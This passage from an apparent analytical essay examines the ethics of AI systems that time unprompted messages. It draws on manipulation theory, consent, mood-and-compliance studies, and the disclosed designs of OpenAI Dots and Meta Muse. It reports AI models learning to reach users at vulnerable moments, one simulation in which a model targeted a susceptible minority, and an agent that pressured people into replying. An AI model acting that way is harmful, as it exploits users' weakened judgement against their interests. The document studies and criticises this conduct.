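His alternative requires that the manipulator aim for someone to do, think or feel something, and not care whether the chosen method shows the person any reasons there may be for it. This first version assumes a manipulator with intentions. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, extends the idea to systems without intentions by looking at what a method of influence is for. A recommender system, for example, picks the next video to hold the viewer's attention, whether or not the viewer has a good reason to watch it. Klenk also describes software that tests designs for a website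 and automatically adopts the most effective one. An owner who wants only more sales may end up with a manipulative design without meaning to trick anyone.

A timing model trained on replies does much the same with moments. If it predicts more quick replies to a message about a savings plan at 1 a.m. than at lunchtime, it selects 1 a.m. It doesn't account for whether the user could compare the plan's costs more clearly at lunch. The model therefore selects the time without regard to her reasons, even if the whole message is true.

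Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, suggests detecting indifference by comparing the method a sender used with the one the sender would have chosen in order to show the person her reasons. A sender with that aim would probably have written at lunchtime, so the difference between lunchtime and the time actually chosen is a sign of indifference.

Helpful systems fail the test too. HeartSteps sends a suggestion when it predicts that doing so will lead to extra steps, and doesn't estimate whether the person can see why a walk would be worthwhile. Klenk acknowledges that the test could count every generative AI system as manipulative. He also doesn't think manipulation in his sense is always wrong, since parents of small children often have good grounds for it. The test is therefore better at identifying influence that needs a justification than at condemning it. A user's consent might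 justify such influence, but Klenk leaves open whether it can.

### Four questions and three cases

Together, these arguments about commitment and manipulation lead to four questions about a proactive message.

1. Whose goal does the message serve?
2. Does the user know how the sender chose the time?
3. Would the user endorse the message later?
4. Can the user stop the messages easily?

A message can serve the user's goal and still earn the sender money, as messages from a paid quit-smoking app do. But a goal can be harmful even if the user chose it. Schelling notes that people trying to lose weight don't always deserve help, and mentions girls with anorexia who have trained themselves to vomit. An app that urged such a user to skip meals whenever she felt hungry would harm her, even though she had asked for the messages and they served her stated goal.

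The second question asks for more than a line in a privacy notice. Susser and colleagues argue that people can't neutralize manipulation unless they know who is trying to influence them, by what strategy and why. "We use your activity to improve notifications" may be true, but it doesn't tell the user that the model favours hours when she seldom refuses. (Participants in Ally+ would have had to answer no, since the researchers concealed the aim until the end.)

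Later endorsement matters even when the user agreed in advance. Hallich (2024), in *Ulysses revisited*, argues that a Ulysses contract protects doctors from blame for treating a patient who refuses, but that the treatment was right only if the patient consents to it afterwards. By the same reasoning, an app's makers are not to blame for sending a prompt the user requested, but sending it was wrong if the user still resents it the next day.

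Schelling doubts that later thanks settle the matter. He recalls a film in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg. Ahab might well thank them afterwards, but by then he would no longer be in pain. The smoker at breakfast is also judging a night she no longer has to get through, so her endorsement is good evidence but not proof.

Schelling describes a legal rule that companies could copy. In the US, a person can't bind a weight-loss camp in advance to keep her when she asks to leave. An app that kept sending craving prompts after a user told it to stop would go beyond what the law allows the camp. But an easy exit weakens the commitment, since she is most likely to use it in the middle of a craving. As a compromise, the app could stop at once and ask her the next afternoon whether she wants the prompts back.

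Users need an easy way to leave a service even when they understand how it works. Klenk gives the example of a "roach motel", a subscription that is tiring to cancel. Customers can see clearly what the company is doing and still fail to cancel.

The table applies the questions to the craving prompt, a shop's discount on a coat, and an assistant's message to a man whose relationship has just ended. The assistant asks kindly how he is coping, chats for a while and then offers him a subscription.

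| Question | Requested craving prompt | Discount at 1 a.m. | Check-in and offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal? | Hers | The shop's, though she may want a coat | His at first, then the company's |
| Does the user know how the sender chose the time? | Yes, she set the rule | No | Only in part |
| Would the user endorse it later? | Probably | Doubtful | Perhaps the check-in, less surely the offer |
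| Can the user stop it? | Yes, if the app mutes on request | She can unsubscribe, but may be stuck with the coat | Only if refusing offers doesn't end the check-ins |

The craving prompt does best, and the discount does badly on most counts. But suppose the shopper had asked the shop to tell her as soon as the coat dropped below a certain price, at any hour. The same message at 1 a.m. would serve her purpose, and she would know why it had come. So the hour alone can't be what makes the original discount message wrong. A one-hour deadline would still be a problem because it would pressure her to decide while she was tired.

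The check-in is a harder case because it combines a kind message with a sales offer. The man may be grateful for the kindness, which may make the offer harder to refuse. He knows that the assistant remembers the breakup, but he can't tell whether it wrote on Sunday evening because he tends to be lonely then or because lonely people tend to subscribe. Asking whether he would endorse the whole conversation could hide this problem, since the kindness might outweigh the sale in his answer.

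The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, writes in its discussion of AI agents that consent has a subject, a scope and a duration. Someone who gives a clinician information for one purpose hasn't agreed to every later use of it. Likewise, a man who tells an assistant about a breakup because he wants comfort hasn't given the company permission to use it to time sales offers. The company could offer him the subscription on another day, at a time unrelated to his mood. If the offer sells only when it follows the comforting words, that strongly suggests the sale depends on reaching him at that moment.

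### When the model changes after the user agrees

Suppose the smoker agrees in January to prompts when she is near her old smoking corner or taps a button marked "craving". She can foresee what this rule will do. She also lets the app learn other times to message her, and by March it writes mostly on nights when she can't sleep, because she answers fastest then. Nobody could have warned her about this in January, because the model hadn't learned it yet.

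Advance commitment doesn't easily cover those nights. A Ulysses contract typically depends on a person expecting a period of impaired judgement, as *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* notes. She made arrangements for the cravings she expected, but not for sleeplessness, which the model detected on its own.

In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) describe a similar gap in consent to brain implants. Before surgery, trial participants agree that doctors will remove the device when the study ends, but some come to depend on it and feel that it is part of themselves. Zhao and Lin argue that the original consent can lose its authority by then, even if it was fully valid when given.

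The comparison with a phone app is loose, because their argument depends on a device that has become part of how a person acts, and few people feel that way about a reminder. But the smoker's case is clearer in one respect, because the rule itself has changed since the smoker agreed to it, whereas with an implant mainly the person has changed.

A defender of adaptive models can answer that people consent to purposes as well as rules. If a user asks a friend to call whenever she seems to be struggling, the friend may learn signs that she never mentioned, and she would hardly object. This argument is good for a model that learns from whether her cravings pass, but poor for one that learns from whether she replies. The friend would stop calling after realizing that the calls only kept her awake, while the second model would count every reply as a success.

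Zhao and Lin propose asking for consent again at intervals. A timing app could easily do this, for instance by telling the user once a month that it now writes mostly after midnight and asking whether to continue. Zhao and Lin would also treat leaving a study and agreeing to lose the implant as separate decisions. Similarly, a timing app could let the user turn off the learning but keep the prompts.

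Renewed consent works well for changes the user can recognize, such as a shift in hours, but badly if the model has learned a combination of phone signals that neither she nor the company can interpret. It also comes after as much as a month of messages she might have refused. A request for consent is itself a proactive message, so a model that timed it to get a quick yes would recreate the original problem. The user should choose when that request arrives, preferably at an hour when she is rested.

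Limits on what the model may learn apply from the start. A limit on hours is the firmest, because a model that can't send anything between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. can't learn to get around the rule. She would need an exception for the craving button, or she would lose the help she wanted at 1 a.m. A ban on sales messages is nearly as firm. A ban on inferring her mood is much weaker, because the model can use ordinary phone signals as a proxy for mood. The strictest limit is to stop the learning altogether and use a static model. The adaptive model in Ally+ showed no clear advantage, so users might lose little.

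With both safeguards, the model stays within bounds the smoker understood, and she has a say in what it learns within them. The safeguards help less if the messages have changed what she approves of. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that bypassing their reason is a legitimate form of persuasion, and argues that designers shouldn't simply accept the users' new opinion. Months of late-night conversations could lead the smoker to endorse messages she would have refused in January. If the company had kept her January answers, it could see that her view had changed, but not whether the app had changed it.

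## Do people reply or give in more when they are vulnerable?

In the earlier example of a message at 1 a.m., a model trained on replies sent messages during the day or at night depending on how many people answered at night. The dispute between the designers and their critics therefore depends partly on whether people reply more when they are most vulnerable, which researchers can measure.

The harm a message can do also depends on whether people who reply are easier to sway when they are tired, sad or lonely. Reply rates and compliance can move in opposite directions. For example, an exhausted woman might ignore nine messages and then agree to whatever the tenth proposes.

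Most of the evidence on replies comes from ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. Researchers who use it worry about unanswered prompts because if people skip the surveys on their worst days, the data will make them look happier than they are. Studies using this method also give a good idea of when a model trained on replies would send messages.

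### Mood and unanswered surveys

*From Markers to Interventions* (Sarker, 2016) describes a field study, first published in 2014, of 30 students who smoked every day. For a week, their phones sent them up to 20 surveys a day with 42 questions each, and they earned a small payment for each survey. Sarker counted a student as available if they started the survey within about two minutes. The students were more available when they felt happy or energetic than when they felt stressed. They were least available at work or while driving, and most available when walking outside.

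The students reported their mood in the survey, so Sarker could compare quick answers with slow ones but had no mood report for unanswered surveys. This problem affects the whole field. One way around it is to use the last answer before a missed survey, as Murray, Brown and colleagues (2023) did with 260 young adults in *Prompt-level predictors of compliance in an ecological momentary assessment study*. People who reported more stress or more negative feelings at one prompt were more likely to miss the next. Of the specific negative feelings, only being upset predicted a missed prompt, and drinking alcohol did not predict one. But a feeling can pass between two prompts, which Murray and colleagues name as the main weakness of their study.

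*Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used sensors to estimate people's moods when they didn't answer a survey. For ten days, 45 healthy adults in Belgium wore a chest patch and a wristband and received ten surveys a day by text message. Each survey paid €0.50 and closed if they didn't start it within 90 seconds. Participants answered 79% of the surveys. Their answers gave a mood score from 13 to 91, with higher scores for worse moods, and the researchers trained a model to estimate this score from signals such as heartbeat, sweat and skin temperature. The average estimated score was 30.9 for unanswered surveys and 27.7 for answered ones.

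That gap is small compared with the model's typical error of more than seven points. Heart rate was among the signals linked to worse moods, but it also rises when someone is cycling to work and can't answer a text within 90 seconds. Some people who appeared to be in a bad mood may have been exercising.

Two other results from King and colleagues are more convincing because they use only moods that people reported. When the researchers sorted moments into two groups by body signals alone, people answered 85% of surveys in one group and 78% in the other, where their reported moods were three points worse. The researchers also built a model to predict replies. Among answered surveys, mood scores averaged 25 when the model had predicted a reply and 26.1 when it had not, with higher scores meaning worse moods. A system that wrote only when the model predicted a reply would therefore have reached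 these people in slightly better moods, contrary to what the critics fear.

*Identifying Occasion-Level Predictors of Momentary Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment* sent 205 participants four prompts a day for two weeks and asked them afterwards about the prompts they had missed. They were most likely to answer when their stress, time pressure and mood were at "typical" levels. On this evidence, a model trained on replies would avoid messaging people during both crises and celebrations. Participants also answered more when they were at home and when they were alone. Both conditions are harmless in themselves, but people are usually at home on lonely evenings too.

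Two studies found no link. In *Design Guidelines for Improving Mobile Sensing Data Collection*, Slade, Benzo and Washington (2024) sent 145 students one question a day about their stress for 30 days. The 28 students with high average stress answered about as often as the other 117 (p = 0.34). Because this compares different students, it could miss a student who answers reliably overall but less often on the most stressful days. The students also had until midnight to answer a notification sent at 7:30 a.m., so the study reveals little about timing.

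The other null result comes from people in more serious distress. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* followed adults in Germany who were starting psychotherapy and found that suicidal thoughts at one prompt did not predict missing a later one (p = 0.86). Having just sought treatment, they may have had a particular reason to keep answering.

Overall, stress and low mood seem to slightly reduce replies to research surveys. But answering a long questionnaire takes effort, and people may respond differently to a message that offers them something.

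### Offers of help at bad moments

Jaremba, O'Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing just-in-time adaptive interventions for interpersonal distress*, studied whether people accept help just after reporting a bad moment. Their 77 participants, mostly students, had symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold and received four surveys a day for four weeks. After the first five days, the app offered a short exercise whenever one of five ratings, such as low mood or criticism from others, was unusually high for that person. Depending on their group, participants were offered either a breathing exercise or a set of questions about how they and others saw the situation. Because each offer followed a survey, the researchers knew how people felt whether or not they accepted.

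Participants ignored 79.3% of 5,892 offers. The table shows how the odds of ignoring an offer changed with the person's situation, and what each change would mean for someone who normally ignores 79% of them.

| Change | Odds of ignoring the offer | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Stress higher by one standard deviation | × 1.21 | 82% |
| Criticism higher by one standard deviation | × 1.22 | 82% |
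| Mood better by one standard deviation | × 1.22 | 82% |
| One more person in contact since the last survey | × 0.83 | 76% |
| One more rating over its threshold | × 0.69 | 73% |

Jaremba and colleagues conclude that people accept help most readily when they are in "manageable distress". People see no need for help when they are in a good mood, and lack the capacity to use it when they are highly stressed.

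The table only partly fits this. Each row changes one factor and holds the rest constant, but in bad moments several factors usually worsen together. Suppose stress rises by one standard deviation, mood falls by the same amount, and one more rating crosses its threshold. The odds of ignoring the offer are then multiplied by 1.21 ÷ 1.22 × 0.69, or 0.68, and the share ignored falls to about 72%. In this trial, people were more likely to accept when all three were worse, although higher stress alone made them less likely to. A model trained on acceptance could well have learned to pick out people with several problems at once.

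People felt no better at the next survey, about two hours later, than when the app offered the exercise, with differences below 0.06 standard deviations. Even though psychologists designed the exercise, acceptance was a poor guide to short-term benefit here.

Being distressed is also different from wanting help. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, an app prompted 25 people to contact someone they knew. At each survey, the app randomly picked one of four rules for sending the prompt: send it if distress passed a fixed cutoff, send it if distress was unusually high for that person, send it if the person said that talking to someone would help right now, or never send it.

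The fixed distress cutoff led to 221 prompts and the stated wish for support to only 46, so people can't have wanted to talk most of the times they were distressed. Participants rated the timing of those 46 prompts much higher and sought support after 43% of them, compared with 22% or 23% of prompts under the two distress rules.

For a health app, this is a reason to ask people what they want. It is less reassuring for an assistant that sells things, because a model trained on whether people act would learn to favour moments when they want to talk. Those may be the moments when people most welcome a kind message and find it hardest to refuse an offer attached to it.

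People's own opinions about stress are divided. Winkens, Sonneveld and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support for Healthy Food Choices*, had 14 adults in the Netherlands use an app that suggested healthier food at set times and near shops and restaurants. After each prompt, the app asked how they felt and whether they were open to prompts at that place and time. They said yes to the place 53 times out of 54 and to the time 51 times out of 53. These figures are weak evidence of receptivity, because someone who wasn't open to a prompt would probably not have answered the question.

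The questionnaire at the end is more useful. Eight people said calm was a good state for receiving prompts, eight said stress was, and nine said anger was a bad one. Some said they snacked more under stress and were glad of the reminder. Only six of the 49 prompts that participants rated for usefulness had arrived when they felt stressed, which is too few to show whether stress is a good time for them.

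### Boredom

*When Attention is not Scarce* (Pielot and colleagues, 2015), which offered content to bored phone users, comes closer to what a commercial assistant might do. The researchers collected 4,398 reports of boredom from 54 phone users over two weeks. They trained a model to infer boredom from signs such as the time of day, how intensively people were using the phone and how recently they had been in touch with others. Given one bored moment and one other moment, the model identified the bored one up to 83% of the time. In a test with only 16 participants, bored people engaged more with the recommended content.

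Stress and boredom therefore seem to have opposite effects on replies, since stressed people have too much to attend to and bored people too little. The woman lying awake a week after her last cigarette could be either stressed or bored, and repeatedly locking and unlocking her phone, which Künzler and colleagues linked to boredom, would fit both. If sleepless people behave more like bored people than stressed ones, the survey studies would be a poor guide to how they respond at night. However, boredom may not make people easier to exploit.

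### What makes people give in

Researchers who study compliance often randomly assign people to an induced state and then ask them for something. This avoids the problem of missing mood data, but the setting is artificial.

In one experiment, people who had not slept were more likely to sign a false confession. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had 88 people work on computer tasks and warned them not to press the Escape key because it could erase data. Half of them later slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, each person was asked to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. At the first request, 18% of the rested people signed, compared with 50% of those who had not slept. After a second request, the figures were 39% and 68%.

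A whole night without sleep is a stronger treatment than being awake at 1 a.m., and signing a statement in a laboratory differs from paying for a subscription. The result is still relevant to the argument about exploitation because it concerns people agreeing to something against their own interests. It applies to tiredness rather than the hour itself, since a nurse halfway through a night shift may be as alert at 1 a.m. as other people are at lunchtime.

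Sadness seems to affect spending. In *Misery Is Not Miserly* (2008), Cryder, Lerner and colleagues showed people either a sad or a neutral film clip, then let them bid for a water bottle. The sad group offered $2.11 on average and the neutral group $0.56, though a study of only 33 people can't reliably estimate the size of the difference. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Li and Weber ran three experiments on patience. The typical sad participant would accept 13% to 34% less money to avoid a three-month wait. Disgust had no such effect, so not every bad mood makes people less patient. This impatience would make a discount that expires in an hour harder to resist.

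The closest experiments to loneliness are ones that make people feel rejected. In *Social Exclusion Causes People to Spend and Consume Strategically in the Service of Affiliation* (Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, 2011), excluded people were more willing to buy a product that showed membership of a group and to spend money in line with a partner's tastes, but they were not more willing to buy just anything. They spent to win someone's company, which is worrying if the seller is a chatbot that provides company. However, these experiments tested a few minutes of rejection in a laboratory, which differs from months of living alone.

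Good moods can also make people less careful. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) found in *Mood and Persuasion* that people in a bad mood were persuaded by strong arguments but not by weak ones, while people in a good mood responded about equally to both. Forgas found in *Affective Influences on Self-Disclosure* (2011) that happy people revealed more intimate information about themselves than sad people. A model that shifted its messages towards times when people are in better moods, as the data from King and colleagues suggest it would, might therefore still reach people when they are susceptible, possibly including the man in high spirits after his pay rise.

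### A theory of willpower that failed

For years, the best-known reason to expect people's self-control to weaken during the day was ego depletion, the claim that self-control runs down with use. In *Spent Resources*, Vohs and Faber (2007) reported that people who had just controlled their attention or behaviour felt stronger urges to buy and spent more on impulse. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

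Hagger then helped lead a test in 23 laboratories, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016). Across 2,141 people the effect was 0.04, and the margin of error included zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the task was unsuitable. Vohs, who had co-written the shopping study, organised another test in 36 laboratories, using procedures that experts on the theory had helped choose. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) included 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06.

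These failures remove one reason to think that people are easier to manipulate on an ordinary evening, after a day of small decisions. The tests used a few minutes of tedious work, so they don't show whether lost sleep has that effect. The failures are also a reason for caution about the studies of sadness and rejection, which come from the same period and often used similarly small samples.

### Persuasion by chatbots

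Research on chatbots can measure influence in larger groups, though it has mostly concerned opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

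The small covert effect is evidence against the idea that an assistant can steadily reshape its users without their noticing. But the experiment doesn't test timing, because the chatbot argued when the topic arose and didn't choose moments when the user was tired or upset. The result therefore averages over good and bad moments. Openness also wasn't the only difference between the covert and open versions, since a conversation devoted to persuasion can contain far more argument than occasional remarks.

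A sales message sent at a susceptible moment is more like the single conversation, because it needs to work only once and the user can't undo a non-refundable purchase by changing her mind the next morning. But it would be just as wrong to treat the 21 points as a measure of what good timing could achieve, because people change their views on economic policy for different reasons than they spend money at night.

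### How far the sceptics are right

In the survey studies, stressed and unhappy people answer somewhat less on average. A model trained on replies should therefore learn to leave them alone, even without an added safeguard. These averages are a good argument against the claim that training on replies must lead to exploitation.

The case weakens if the company rewards purchases instead of replies. The number of sales a message brings then depends on two things:

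sales per message = share who reply × share of those who give in

If tired people gave in to an offer 2.8 times as often as rested people, the ratio at the first request in the false-confession study, replies would have to fall by 64% before tired moments brought fewer sales. In the data from King and colleagues, people sent only 8% fewer replies in the group of moments with worse moods. A ratio of 2.8 is surely too high for ordinary tiredness and shopping, but even a 10% rise in giving in would outweigh an 8% drop in replies. Not replying therefore protects stressed people much better from a model trained on replies than from one trained on sales.

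Averages can also hide the people most at risk. Imagine 100 users who all answer 30% of messages when calm. Under stress, 90 of them answer 20%, and the other ten, who reach for the phone when they are upset, answer 60%. The average under stress is 24%, so a static model that can detect stress will avoid messaging anyone who is stressed. An adaptive model with enough data will avoid stressful moments for the 90 and choose them for the ten. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model learned through training to identify a susceptible minority of 2%, although those users had been built to reward harmful answers.

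The last difficulty is that research surveys differ from a friendly chatbot's messages. Surveys take effort, and though participants are often paid, they get little else in return. A chatbot that asks how someone is doing may appeal most to people who have nobody else to talk to. The studies also provide little evidence about the middle of the night. The social-support app sent its prompts between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and its researchers excluded two people for working night shifts. Jaremba and colleagues scheduled their surveys around sleep, and Sarker's students took off their sensors before bed.

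### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure both replies and compliance in a micro-randomized trial. It might run for three weeks with 300 people who already use a friendly assistant and agree to receive messages at unpredictable hours, including at night.

1. On a rested afternoon, each participant chooses between €3 now and €5 on Friday. Those who choose the €5 have said what they prefer when they can think it over. (The researchers would adjust the amounts for anyone who took the €3.)
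2. At random times, the assistant sends nothing, a friendly question, or a friendly question followed by an offer of the €3 to anyone who replies. Taking it counts as giving in.
3. The next day, participants report how they felt at the time of every message, including the ones they ignored. A wristband records their sleep, so the results don't depend on memory alone.
4. They can also swap the €3 back for the €5, which shows whether they endorse their choice.

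The researchers should tell participants at the start that some offers will be bad deals. This would make people warier, and they would probably give in less often at all hours, but most of the difference between good and bad moments should remain. Nobody would lose more than €2, and the researchers could repay any losses.

The table shows how two kinds of model would respond to the possible results.

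| Replies at bad moments | Giving in after a reply | Model trained on replies | Model trained on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | No change | Avoids bad moments | Avoids them |
| Fewer | More | Avoids them | Seeks them if the rise in giving in outweighs the fall in replies |
| More | No change | Seeks them | Seeks them |
| More | More | Seeks them | Seeks them, with the most harm |

For stress and tiredness, the existing studies point weakly towards the second row. For boredom and loneliness, they don't favour any row.

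The trial would need many messages, because bad moments are a minority and only some people reply. Suppose that 15% of messages arrive at bad moments, that replies fall from 30% to 24% at those times, and that giving in rises from 10% to 15% of replies. Detecting the fall in replies would take roughly 3,200 messages, and detecting the rise in giving in about 12,000 that carry the offer. With two such messages a day, 300 people would receive 12,600 in three weeks. (Messages to the same person aren't independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher.)

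Finding the minority who reply more when they are upset would take longer. Each person would receive only about six messages at bad moments in three weeks. The researchers would need around 24 such messages, which would take nearly three months, to tell a reply rate of 60% from one of 30% in a single person. An adaptive model would need about as much data to learn this about that person, but an assistant that writes ten times a day could collect it in a little over two weeks.

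## What companies are known to do with vulnerable moments

A timing model can drift towards moments when users are susceptible if it keeps learning from them and the product can message them first. This drift does the most harm when the company earns money from what users do next. OpenAI and Meta have described much about their assistants, including what prompts them to message users, which data they read and who approves a purchase. Neither company appears to have disclosed what reward, if any, shapes the timing. Without that information, any claim about whether these products target vulnerable moments is a guess, and the claim that they do is inferred from incentives.

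### What leads Dots and Muse to write

Pulse, an earlier proactive feature of ChatGPT, delivered its updates once a day, so a timing model would have had almost nothing to learn about when to send them. Adam Fry, who led the product, told the technology newsletter Platformer that Pulse curates its background work into "a set of insights and updates for you each day".

OpenAI's Dots have more freedom. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot "looks for ways to help in the background". It uses read-only tools to check the apps the user has connected. When one early tester forgot to invoice a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.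 In late October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that a dot would text its user "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you", at first only for Pro subscribers in the US.

As Meta (2026) describes it, Muse has similar freedom. It keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or it needs approval. It also remembers details a person mentioned only once and uses them to make unprompted suggestions, for instance by turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

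Most of these examples start from an event or a task. In another of OpenAI's examples, the internet bill goes up and the dot looks for a better deal. Ally+ instead started with a greeting and used the phone's state to find a good time to send it. Event triggers leave less room for the timing to drift, but they don't determine exactly when a message is sent. If a price drops at 1 a.m., an assistant could write at once or wait until breakfast, and neither company seems to have explained how its assistant chooses or whether past replies affect the choice.

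| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a message | A finding in connected apps, a scheduled check, a request for approval | A change in a task, a request for approval, a remembered detail |
| Data | ChatGPT memory and connected apps | Conversations, remembered details and connected apps |
| What users can limit | What the dot does on its own; they can also pause it | App access, memories, use of their data for AI training |
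| Purchases | With the user's approval | With the user's approval |
| Advertising | OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT; any link to dots is unclear | Meta keeps Muse conversations out of its ad systems |
| Reward behind the timing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The data in the second row differ from those Ally+ used. Neither company mentions battery level or screen locks, but someone's email can reveal a breakup or a missed loan payment far more directly than a motionless phone can. ChatGPT users in the US can also connect their bank accounts and credit scores, according to OpenAI's release notes, though it isn't clear whether a dot can use them. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested needed only a customer's remark about being short of money to use it as an argument for buying.

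Users can restrict what the assistants do more easily than when the assistants message them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences for a dot's actions, and a separate check that runs before the dot acts. A user might be able to forbid messages at night with such a rule, but a check on actions is unlikely to stop a harmless-looking message that arrives at a bad time.

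### Learning and money

OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, describes dots as agents that learn continually from feedback and pick up the user's preferences and ways of thinking. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that a dot begins with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user.

"Learning" could mean two different things. OpenAI could be retraining a model on people's reactions, as in the experiments on user feedback, or the dot could be keeping notes about the user and reading them before it acts. Notes could also produce a kind of drift. If a dot noted "answers quickly after midnight" and then wrote more often after midnight, its timing would have changed without any retraining and without anyone choosing the new hours. The user could at least read and delete such a note, which nobody can do with a weight inside a model.

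Meta may train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. This policy meets the condition of continual learning in a broad sense, but it doesn't show that Meta trains Muse on replies, or that the training affects when Muse writes.

Both products can handle payments. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, and Meta didn't say in its announcement whether it takes a share. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI is giving Plus subscribers in the US access to Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve.

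Requiring approval protects people from purchases they never agreed to, but it protects them less from bad timing, because a tired person can tap "approve" at 1 a.m. as easily as "buy".

Subscriptions create different incentives from sales. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that dots take a lot of computing power, which was one reason for starting with the more expensive plans. A company that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for every extra conversation benefits more from renewals than from replies, so it has some reason to keep messages few and welcome. Advertising would weaken that reason. OpenAI's help pages list an Ads Manager for ChatGPT and a product called Sponsored Agents, but do not connect either to dots.

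Meta has made a firmer commitment for Muse than for its older assistant, Meta AI. It says that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data stored on its dedicated machine, with Meta's ad systems. Meta began using conversations with Meta AI as signals for advertising under a change that Fortune (2025) reported, although it told the magazine that no ads would appear inside the chats. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) lists prompts, requested actions and feedback given to the AI among the data that Facebook collects under the revised policy. *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (Axios, August 2026) noted that the company's privacy policy still allowed it to use shared data for ad targeting.

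Keeping Muse's data away from advertisers removes one way to exploit users. But Muse also has paid plans, and Meta could train an assistant to persuade users to upgrade without sharing any conversations with advertisers. There is no evidence that Meta does this.

### Companions that write after a silence

Users can judge an assistant's message by whether it was useful, because that is its purpose. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares assistants with AI companions, finds that some companions send messages unrelated to any task. One called Miru sends a short, friendly greeting when the user has been quiet for a long time or has left a message unanswered. Another, N.E.K.O, invites people to play small games. GAIA, an assistant, acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not for plans the user merely mentioned.

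Miru greets users who have gone quiet, a documented case of a system writing because of a rough sign of the user's state. Those users may be on holiday, bored with the app or too low to talk to anyone, and they get the greeting in every case. *A Life of Its Own* also suggests that turning down a "thinking of you" message may feel like rebuffing the agent, whereas dismissing a reminder feels like switching off a feature. People may therefore answer companions out of politeness, and training a model on replies would count every polite answer as a success.

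One companion's records show how few such messages succeed. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), the system generated 56,289 candidate thoughts under three proactive triggers and expressed 441 of them. Of the 428 messages that appear in the conversation log, 96, or 22.4%, drew an answer within an hour. When the companion was replying to something the user had written, 72.6% of its messages did. (That comparison flatters the replies, since they go to somebody who is already in the conversation.)

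The companion mostly stayed silent because of a rule against repetition, which blocked any theme from the AI's last five turns and fired on 62.6% of all evaluations. This kind of rule keeps a companion from becoming tiresome but doesn't account for how the user is feeling. Nearly four in five messages went unanswered for an hour, so a company that wanted more replies would have a reason to try learning when to send them.

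### Unprompted messages from an AI teammate

The best account of how people receive proactive AI messages is a workplace study by researchers at Google, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026). Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company used a proactive agent, which the study calls Team Agent. It joined their group chats, documents and bug trackers, and could send private messages. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

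People welcomed some interruptions. One person liked a suggestion to turn a long chat exchange into a meeting. Another was pleased when the agent asked two people who were taking over a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread. Someone whose work had strayed from the team's plan was glad to get a private message from the agent. The agent also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

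Very similar messages annoyed people when the agent misread what was going on. It mistook a debate that colleagues were enjoying for a conflict and offered to set up a meeting. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It missed the sarcasm in a joke and privately objected to the tone, which "freaked" out a colleague of the person who made the joke. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent could read the volume and pace of a conversation but not its social meaning. Phone signals can likewise show that someone is awake and typing but not why.

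The agent once left many comments on a team's documents, flagging differences between versions as errors. Developers opened the notifications the next morning and lost working time to them. A model trained on quick responses would have rated this a good time to send them, because people were at their desks and looked at once. The agent's meeting offers had a similar flaw. One participant pointed out that colleagues then had to reject a meeting neither of them had wanted, so the agent could get an answer by making it awkward not to reply.

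Consent mattered too, and an opt-in list didn't guarantee it. Each team had a list of people the agent could message privately, which members were supposed to join by choice. One participant still complained that, as far as they could remember, nobody on the team had agreed to private messages. Another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" and said it had asserted its space without earning it. Several people wanted an agent to start with small tasks on request, and to be allowed to act unprompted only after it had done those well.

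The interviews can't show how common any of these reactions were, because the researchers deliberately recruited both enthusiasts and critics. Nobody was trying to sell the participants anything, either. The study does show that even employees who are used to experimenting with AI can find a proactive message unwelcome when they are able to answer it.

### Emotional pressure at the goodbye

Companion apps provide the closest evidence on messages tied to a particular moment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets and in more than half of very long ones.

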